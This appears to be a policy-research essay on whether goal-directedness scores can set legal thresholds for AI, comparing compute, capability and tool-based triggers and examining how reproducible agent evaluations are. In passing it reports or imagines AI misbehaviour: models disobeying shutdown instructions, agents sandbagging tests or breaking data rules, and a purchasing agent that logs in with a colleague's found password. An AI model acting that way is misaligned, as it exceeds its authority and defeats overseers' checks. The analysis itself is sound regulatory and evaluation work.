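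These are worst-case results, and a doctor might know enough biology to rule out one of the two models. They also concern which action a system will take rather than how strongly it pursues its goal. Both versions of the medical AI do all they can to help patients recover, so a perfect measure would give them the same score. This is a problem for a legal threshold because a regulator couldn't tell from the score what the system will do.

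The assumption of a world model has some theoretical support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned one. An examiner can extract it by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and watching which option it pursues. For example, if an event follows an action half the time and the agent performs optimally on goals of up to 51 steps, the examiner can recover that probability to within 0.1. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result. The extraction method requires an agent that accepts whatever goals the examiner sets, so it would not work on the medical AI, which has a single fixed goal. It also does not work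 on agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action.

### What this means for a test before release

A test before release records a system's behavior in one environment and is used to predict its behavior in another. The formula for the medical AI suggests that this works when the test includes most of the conditions the system will meet in use, and that regulators should deliberately vary those conditions instead of repeating one standard test.

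*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies how easily testing can miss rare conditions. A self-driving car might meet snow only occasionally in testing but on nearly every trip once someone in a cold region buys it. If a condition appears in one of every 10,000 test cases, examiners need about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the system behaved completely differently in that one case, its average score would hardly change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes an "evaluation gap" and warns that test performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behavior.

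Behavioral tests can still forecast well when they closely resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

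The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting a misbehavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. These forecasts cover single replies in ChatGPT. Agents that rely heavily on tools are harder to simulate because a tool's output can depend on outside conditions, but the researchers report promising results from simulating the tools too. The method could be useful to regulators, who might not need a company's private logs, because public collections of conversations gave weaker but still informative predictions.

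### What probes found inside GPT-OSS-20B

If different world models can produce the same behavior, an obvious remedy is to look for the world model inside the system. Arghal and colleagues tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They wanted internal evidence because a system may fail for lack of ability rather than lack of a goal, and because a system with harmful goals may behave well in order to achieve them.

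In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B moved one square at a time through square grids that it could see in full. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares, and obstacle density ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze with no circular paths) in steps of 0.2. The model did ten runs on each of ten grids for every combination of size and density, or 3,000 runs in total. All of its moves were optimal in the open grids, but only two thirds were optimal in the mazes.

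Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With no door, it still sometimes went for the useless key. A third version offered two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent in identical grids without a key.

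The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They used one set of probes to reconstruct the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple linear probe identified 39.1 percent of squares correctly, and a small neural network 75.7 percent. The reconstructed maps were blurry, especially for walls, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the maps' accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 percent, perhaps because its activations then mainly represented the next step.

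Arghal and colleagues used these maps to test whether moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the reconstructed map were accurate. On average, 57.9 percent would have been. They conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. This is plausible, but some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the real grid also explained the model's behavior slightly better than the map did, at about 87 percent versus 82.5 percent. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced each blurry map to a single best guess about where the model and the goal were.

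Another set of probes tested for plans. The best probe predicted the model's first move 41.5 percent of the time before the model began to reason and 66.5 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes were reading plans from the model instead of solving the grids themselves.

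None of this shows that the model used the information the probes found. When the researchers altered activations to move the model's apparent position or goal, its choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once. They regard the causal link as an open question. Even if a probe can find the goal square, the model may have information about where the goal is without trying to get there.

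### What internal evidence would require of a regulator

Anyone can download GPT-OSS-20B and read its activations. The leading companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so a regulator would need either a legal right to inspect them or evaluators working inside the company. Behavioral measures appeal to regulators partly because they require neither.

A regulator would also need known correct answers to train the probes. In a grid, researchers know where everything is and can check a reconstructed map square by square, but they have no comparable record of what a negotiating agent believes about the other side's budget. Probes fitted to one model's activations can't simply be reused on another, so examiners would have to train and validate new ones for each model, and probably after major updates.

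Even good probes need a lot of data from real use. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough to estimate a system's risk with a probe of a given quality, where 1 is perfect and values near 0 are almost useless. At a quality of 0.8, about 62,000 samples guarantee an estimate within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Halving the quality quadruples the number of samples. Srivastava also assumes the examiner can sample from real use, which a regulator often can't do before release.

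Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal evidence can settle the matter, because two systems may pursue the same goal through different internal processes, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches only for something yellow can still reliably find cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. This result is a useful warning, but raw weights are hard to interpret, and Arghal and colleagues did recover relevant information from activations.

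### Can the law settle the choice by convention?

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument alone need not deter a legislature, because law often fixes a measure by convention, as California did with the ratio between breath and blood alcohol. A statute could likewise specify the goal, the outcomes and the tasks, so that everyone calculates the same thing.

Unlike changing the ratio in a breath test, changing the goal in a test of goal-directedness can reverse the order of the systems. If California had chosen a ratio of 2,300 instead of 2,100, every breath result would have risen by the same proportion. More drivers would have been over the limit, but their order would have stayed the same.

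Suppose a mouse chooses among four squares. One contains cheddar, one contains mozzarella and two are empty, and the cheeses move each time. Mouse A goes to the cheddar 70 percent of the time and to each of the other squares 10 percent of the time. Mouse B always goes to a cheese, choosing each kind half the time. Both mice can reach any square they want.

| Goal tested | MEG, mouse A | MEG, mouse B | GD, mouse A | GD, mouse B |
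| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any cheese | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cheddar | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Mouse B scores higher on both measures if the goal is any cheese, and mouse A scores higher on both if the goal is cheddar. A law with a MEG cut-off of 0.4 would cover only B under the first description of the goal and only A under the second. The same could happen with two purchasing agents, depending on whether the examiner tests for buying from an approved supplier or from one particular supplier.

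The unknown-goal version of MEG doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to choose which outcomes to record. If they record only whether the mouse got cheddar, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.14. If they record which cheese it got, if any, A's score stays the same but B's rises to 0.69.

Everitt and colleagues found a fairly stable ranking across their block tasks. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold if the same goal were described differently.

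Choosing the test goal by convention is enough when lawmakers have a reason to care about one particular goal, such as blocking administrators from a system's own weights, because it then doesn't matter if another system would score higher for a different goal. This is much harder to defend for a general threshold meant to catch "highly goal-directed" systems, since the choice of goal could decide which companies the duties apply to. Before adopting such a threshold, a standards body could score the same systems under several reasonable descriptions of the goal. The choice would be harmless if the same systems exceeded the cut-off each time. Otherwise, the statute would need to name the goal it was meant to regulate.

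## The case for triggering legal duties by something else

A legislature that can't settle which goal to test could instead attach duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, to what the model can do, or to the tools and permissions it runs with. One argument for doing so is that the goal usually comes from the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose its own means. If a fraudster tells an agent to empty a bank account, a regulator mainly needs to know whether the agent can do it and has access to the bank's systems.

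### What the law uses now

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed how eleven legal and policy frameworks describe AI agents and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to "explicit or implicit objectives". The definition has no scale for autonomy and does not depend on how strongly a system pursues its objectives.

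The Act does use a numerical threshold for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

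EU law infers a model's capability from the operation count, much as California's presumption for drivers relies on a breath reading. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, computation used, results on capability tests and number of users. The annex presumes a wide reach if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Under capability tests, it mentions the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Goal-directedness is not on the list, though the Commission could perhaps consider a persistence test as evidence about autonomy. No particular result would oblige it to act.

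The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer. Providers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists "goal-pursuing" among model propensities, meaning tendencies rather than abilities, in the same item as power-seeking and harmful resistance to having goals changed. Signatories must consider these propensities as possible sources of systemic risk and evaluate their models for the risks they identify. They must also define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. A company could therefore already include a goal-directedness cut-off in its own safety framework, but the code doesn't prescribe a test, formula or value for one.

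California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) also uses a threshold for training computation, set at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law sets a numerical threshold for goal-directedness, and other laws in force probably don't either, since legislators haven't settled on a definition of an agent.

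### Training compute

Computation appeals to regulators because a developer can work it out before training begins. The usual rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. Using 20 trillion tokens would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model just over the threshold.

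An inspector can check the answer against the hardware records. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 30 days, the total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵. The two methods rely on different evidence and should roughly agree. Researchers have no such independent check for a goal-directedness score. Disputes remain over what to include, such as computation used to generate artificial training data, but a statute can settle those disputes by listing what counts.

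The main objection is that computation is a poor measure of risk. Osmond and Jego point out that a huge model used only to produce single replies has no agency, while a smaller, older model can be highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. Results from Cai and colleagues support this, since a better scaffold let their smallest model match the others without any more training computation.

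A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. A developer could get below the threshold sooner by training a small model on a large model's answers.

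These objections are serious if computation is used as a strict cutoff, but much less so if it only triggers closer review. The Act allows for both kinds of error, since a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a smaller model. But somebody has to notice the smaller model first, which is hard if a company has built an agent for internal use.

### Capability and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

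Capability is closer to what lawmakers worry about, and it is a more cautious basis for a duty than a tendency. A prompt can change how hard a model works, and a customer could change the prompt after a regulator has finished testing. Capability at full effort better indicates the worst a model could do if misused, although better tools can raise capability too. Capability can also be measured in a unit that is easy to understand, such as the time a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete.

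In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that bases its restrictions on capability, computation and observed behavior. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban systems that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks, along with systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such models. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

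The definition of superintelligence has already changed. Sanders and Casar's earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes a test that requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Neither version lists the tasks, so nobody can determine what counts as "most", and it isn't clear whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

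The bill's behavioral test is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that others concern helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

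These are mostly capabilities, and a system could have them without pursuing a goal of its own. A model with the dangerous ability to explain how to make a nerve agent might do so only because a user asked. Deception is closer to goal-directedness but may be too broad a trigger. If deceiving humans were enough to make a system illegal, a purchasing agent that bluffed a human seller about its budget, as Gervais and Nay's agents bluffed each other, would be as illegal as one that lied to its operators about a cyberattack.

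Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argued that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits listed in the bill. Schlangen also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

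Sanders and Casar don't appear to have answered this article directly, but their earlier statements suggest how they might. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. According to the one-page summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, which implies that some systems could stay in use after changes. Sanders has said that when you are racing toward a cliff, "You hit the brakes." Someone with that view may be glad that the traits cover today's leading models.

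That reply defends the policy but not the use of the traits as a threshold. If every leading model already has one of the traits, the list can't help an official decide which model needs attention first, and it adds little to a pause based on computation. The vagueness also matters more here than in most AI laws, because violators could face up to 20 years in prison and, according to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Drivers know the speed limit is a fixed number, but developers have no figure for how much a coding agent must speed up research to do so "greatly".

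Unlike a general score for goal-directedness, the bill names the conduct its sponsors fear, so a court would at least know what evidence was relevant. This part of the bill would be much easier to apply if it defined a test for each trait and set a cut-off for traits that are a matter of degree.

### Execution loops and tools

Osmond and Jego propose basing legal definitions on how engineers build agents. The simplest chatbot gives one answer to a question. An agent's scaffold runs a loop in which the model reasons about the task, takes an action such as querying a database, observes the result and starts again. They regard the step from a single answer to a loop with tools as a difference in kind. In their view, laws that treat autonomy as a sliding scale rest on a misunderstanding of the technology.

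They also argue that, in practice, reserving the word "agentic" for levels 4 and 5 on a scale of autonomy would let a level 3 system escape the rules, even though it already plans and carries out several steps with tools. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly reserves the term for systems that coordinate several smaller agents. A single coding agent with the password to a company's customer database would not fit that description.

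A statute built on the loop could ask questions that an inspector can answer from the code and configuration:

- Does the software return the results of the model's actions to it and let it choose the next one?
- Which tools can change something outside the system, for instance by sending money or deleting records?
- Which of those actions need a person's approval first?

Two competent inspectors should usually agree on the answers. The approach can also put the duty on whoever made the risky decision. Osmond and Jego describe a company that downloads an open-weight model, wraps it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They argue that the AI Act offers no clear way to divide liability between this company and the model's developer. A threshold based on the number of training operations would direct attention to the developer, who may not know about the database.

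Reed and colleagues see the same difficulty along the whole supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses and customers know how they will use the models, but neither has the other's information. Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the agent and give the other firms duties that match their contribution, knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would extend regulation to suppliers like Microsoft.

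The argument against a scale of autonomy goes too far. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. A loop that stops for approval before every payment carries less risk than one that stops only above $10,000, and a regulator would want to distinguish them. Agent rules may well be right to start with the loop, but regulators need something else to rank the systems that have one, or a household calendar assistant will get the same duties as an agent that trades shares.

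They also underestimate how much the model affects an agent's behavior. They write that an agent's purpose is strictly bound by its instructions and the tools it can access, so if it reads data it shouldn't, the developer failed to restrict its access. Better access controls would prevent many accidents, but some models in Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown tests disobeyed explicit instructions. With the same standard scaffold, Cai and colleagues' GPT-4.1 agent completed far more tasks than their GPT-4.1 mini agent, yet a rule based only on design would treat the two as identical.

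Another bill before Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, focuses on the deployment of agents. Introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish guidelines on how organizations can deploy them safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Exactly what counts as an "agent" therefore matters less, because no penalty depends on it.

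### What each trigger would miss

The table compares these triggers with a goal-directedness score on the requirements for a legal measurement. It combines standardization and reproducibility into one requirement because a trigger without a written procedure can hardly give repeatable results.

| Trigger | Standard procedure and repeatable result | Ways to manipulate it | Meaning for a court | What it would miss |
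| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Good, once the law lists what to count | Train a small model on a large one's answers | Clear number, loose link to harm | Small models with powerful tools |
| Capability | Possible for a fixed set of tasks | Underperform on the test | Fairly clear if the tasks resemble real work | Whether the system tends to use the ability |
| Loop and tools | Good for yes-or-no questions | Split one agent into several products | Clear, and close to ordinary product safety | Differences between models in the same scaffold |
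| Listed dangerous traits | Poor without a test for each trait | Avoid displaying the trait under test | Clear subject, vague boundary | Dangers nobody thought to list |
| Goal-directedness score | Poor without a fixed goal, task set and scaffold | Change the prompt, or do badly on the ability test | No settled legal meaning | Capable systems that pursue the tested goal weakly |

Computation and design do best on the first requirement because an inspector can establish them from records without running the system. For the same reason, they give little indication of what the system will do. Two purchasing agents could be built on equally large models, with the same tools and permissions, and still respond differently when a supplier's website rejects their password. One might report the problem and stop, while the other searches the company's shared files for a colleague's password and logs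 in with it. Both are able to find the password, so a capability test wouldn't distinguish them either, and an inspector would have to observe their behavior.

This is the best argument for keeping some behavioral test in the law, but it doesn't require a general score for goal-directedness. An examiner could recreate the situation with the rejected password and see what each agent does. A general score might even mislead, because the agent that stopped could be just as persistent when it has a permitted way forward.

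The law already contains a behavioral test of this narrower kind. Reed and colleagues note that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what amounts to a driving test for self-driving vehicles, as part of a scheme to certify them before use. They caution that such rules are specific to one activity, whereas companies can adapt general-purpose agents to almost anything. A regulator would therefore need separate tests for different jobs, starting with those where mistakes would do the most harm. For instance, an examiner could give an agent that pays invoices a forged invoice, a rejected password and an instruction to stop halfway through a transfer, then record whether it stayed within its authority, without having to judge how goal-directed it was.

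## Would two laboratories get the same score?

Suppose two laboratories test the same invoice-paying agent with a password that gets rejected. In one the agent stops, and in the other it searches for another password. The agent may act differently from one run to the next, or the laboratories may have tested it differently. A court would need to know which explanation is right, because a company that scores just over a cut-off will probably hire a second laboratory.

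Inspectors can determine a system's training computation or design from records. To compute a behavioral score, even one with a fixed formula such as MEG or GD, someone must first log the agent's actions, and many choices affect what the log contains.

### What a test protocol has to fix

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agent results depend heavily on prompts, random sampling, tool versions and changes in the environment. It recommends recording every tool call with its result, and testing several versions of the prompt instead of reporting the best run. The table lists what a written protocol would need to state, with examples from the invoice test.

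| Element | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Exact version, host and test date | A copy of the model saved on a given day |
| Tasks | The tasks, or a rule for generating them, and the starting state | 50 invoices, 10 of them forged |
| Prompts | Every instruction and its position | "Pay all valid invoices" in the system prompt |
| Scaffold | Memory, loop and automatic retries | Whether the software repeats a failed login by itself |
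| Tools | Versions, permissions and error messages | Whether the bank reports "wrong password" or just "error" |
| Sampling settings | Randomness and reasoning effort | The provider's default settings |
| Limits | Steps, time and spending | 40 steps per invoice |
| Exclusions | Which runs to discard, decided before anyone sees the scores | Runs in which the simulated bank crashed |
| Scoring | Formula, judges and treatment of unfinished runs | Whether an agent still trying at step 40 counts as persistent |
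| Repetition | Number of tasks, and of runs on each | 20 runs per invoice |

The scaffold is the hardest entry because it can be part of either the test or the system being tested. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that models need a shared scaffold to be compared, while complete agents can be compared with each using its own.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models across scaffolds. A duty on finished products would therefore rest on more reliable measurements than a duty on models.

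Even the high figures describe rankings, so they are less reassuring for a legal cut-off than they look. If one laboratory's scaffold adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same, but an agent that would have scored 65 passes a cut-off of 70. The benchmarks also measured success at tasks, and goal-directedness scores could be either more or less stable than task scores.

### How far the results move

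*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 67 percent of 15 simulated retail tasks with one scaffold and 40 percent with another. A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent completes. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five.

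Sampling settings can also change the score. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on 500 real software problems. One model solved an average of 31.4 percent at a temperature of 1 and 20.4 percent at a temperature of 0, while another showed no significant difference. Scores varied from run to run even at a temperature of 0, which should in theory remove the randomness, partly because of how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations.

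Rules for excluding runs are easy to overlook. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data use, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding those ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Correcting for runs in which the agent cheats makes sense in a capability test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers check suspected cheating and rescore runs where necessary. In a test of goal-directedness, the same practice could remove the most important evidence. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its job is pursuing the job very hard, so a laboratory that discards the run will report a lower goal-directedness score than one that keeps it.

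The model can also change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka specified each model by name, but the companies hosting the models chose which build to run, and nobody recorded which one. A provider may have withdrawn a model by the time a dispute reaches court, and neither side can repeat the test unless somebody has kept a working copy.

### How many runs are enough?

Even if two laboratories held everything in the table constant, their scores could still differ by chance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a long office task on which the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software started in an identical state. Averages over many tasks are steadier. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a 32-item test five times, 16 items changed between pass and fail, but the overall score typically moved by only about one point out of 100.

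For a single persistence rate, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent persists in 21 of 30 independent runs, or 70 percent. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.16

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 86 percent. Narrowing the margin to five points takes

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 320 runs.

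Suppose the law covers agents that persist in at least 75 percent of runs, and an agent's true rate is 70 percent. If two laboratories each do 30 runs, they will reach opposite verdicts about 40 percent of the time. With 320 runs each, that falls to about 5 percent.

Comparing agents also takes many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that detecting the differences they saw would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent. The weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of comparisons based on three runs.

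Those 320 runs should be spread across more than a few tasks. METR reports that on tasks of roughly 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose persistence follows the same pattern, and the agent persists in half its runs on the mixed tasks. If a laboratory picked ten such tasks at random, its estimate for tasks of that kind would have a margin of error of about 25 points no matter how many runs it did, because another ten tasks could have a different mix.

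*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, here the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. In the example above it is about two thirds, so the laboratory should add tasks before it adds runs. Variety also matters. The GD study used one domain, and Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75.

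More runs also can't remove differences between test designs. Suppose small differences in prompts and scaffolds shift each laboratory's result, with a standard deviation of four points. That figure is only an illustration. Two laboratories that test an agent with a true rate of 70 percent will then differ, 95 percent of the time, by no more than

2.8 × √(0.04² + 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

where n is the number of runs at each laboratory.

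| Runs at each laboratory | Difference from chance alone | Difference from chance and test design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 23 points | 26 points |
| 320 | 7 points | 13 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 11 points |

After a few hundred runs, a regulator would gain more from a tighter protocol than from more runs. Hardy and colleagues found the same in real data. With the scaffolds they had, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have improved the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

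### METR's experience with time horizons

METR has put much more work into its time horizons than researchers have put into any of the goal-directedness scores described so far. A time horizon measures capability. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks, runs each agent several times on each one, and fits a curve:

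chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to new testing software. On the same tasks, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. METR attributed part of o3's decline to the scaffold. On a newer set of tasks, the two software systems gave nearly the same estimate for o3, at 116 and 119 minutes. These comparisons resemble a test by two laboratories, except that one organization ran both systems.

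METR also expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. After both changes, GPT-5's time horizon rose 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the time horizon of one older version of GPT-4 fell 57 percent. METR attributed these differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. Under a law with a three-hour cut-off, METR's revision of its test would have moved GPT-5 above the cut-off and triggered new legal duties.

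The uncertainty grew as models came close to completing every task in the set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but advised against taking the number literally. Few tasks were that long, and people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

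Near that limit, the score depends heavily on choices in the analysis. In a March review of its own method, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. METR also tried counting all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This improved the model's record, but its time horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. A company that missed a legal cut-off for that reason would have strong grounds to challenge the result in court.

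In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, such as designing an AI evaluation, which METR researchers scored themselves. The open-ended work brings human judgment back into the scoring, so a second laboratory would need judges with similar standards to get the same score.

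In January, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. It publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check such calculations. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The individual time horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

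A forecaster can use a reliable trend even when the individual values are uncertain, but a legal threshold depends on the individual value. Outsiders also can't rerun the whole test, because METR keeps about 85 percent of the tasks private. Publishing them would make replication possible but would also let the answers leak into training data.

### What standards bodies have produced

If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow more than 300-fold in three years. A committee that took that long to agree on a set of tasks could find them too easy for the latest agents. Tests of goal-directedness can become outdated in the same way. Newer models, for example, showed almost no drift on the original goal-drift test. Standards bodies may do better to specify how to build and check a test than to prescribe its tasks.

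In November 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, that applies existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose their methods according to the system's risks (ISO, 2025), so two laboratories could presumably both follow the specification, choose different methods and get different scores.

A companion document, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers verification and validation, including simulation, according to MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks. Another proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is closer to what a legal threshold would need. It would standardize benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI, and MLCommons describes its subject as what makes a benchmark useful. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that Singapore made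 the proposal and that the ISO/IEC committee on AI considered it in April 2026. Such a standard could help someone design a good test of goal-directedness even if it did not include one.

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. ExecutiveGov listed its priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury also listed methods for testing agents' performance, resilience, security and compliance. Of these, resilience is closest to persistence, since both concern what an agent does after something fails, but a resilience test measures whether the agent recovers, not how strongly it pursues a goal.

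Goal-directedness does not appear in any of these descriptions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A European protocol for goal-directedness could therefore gain legal force without a new statute, which is a good reason to find out first whether laboratories can reproduce its scores.

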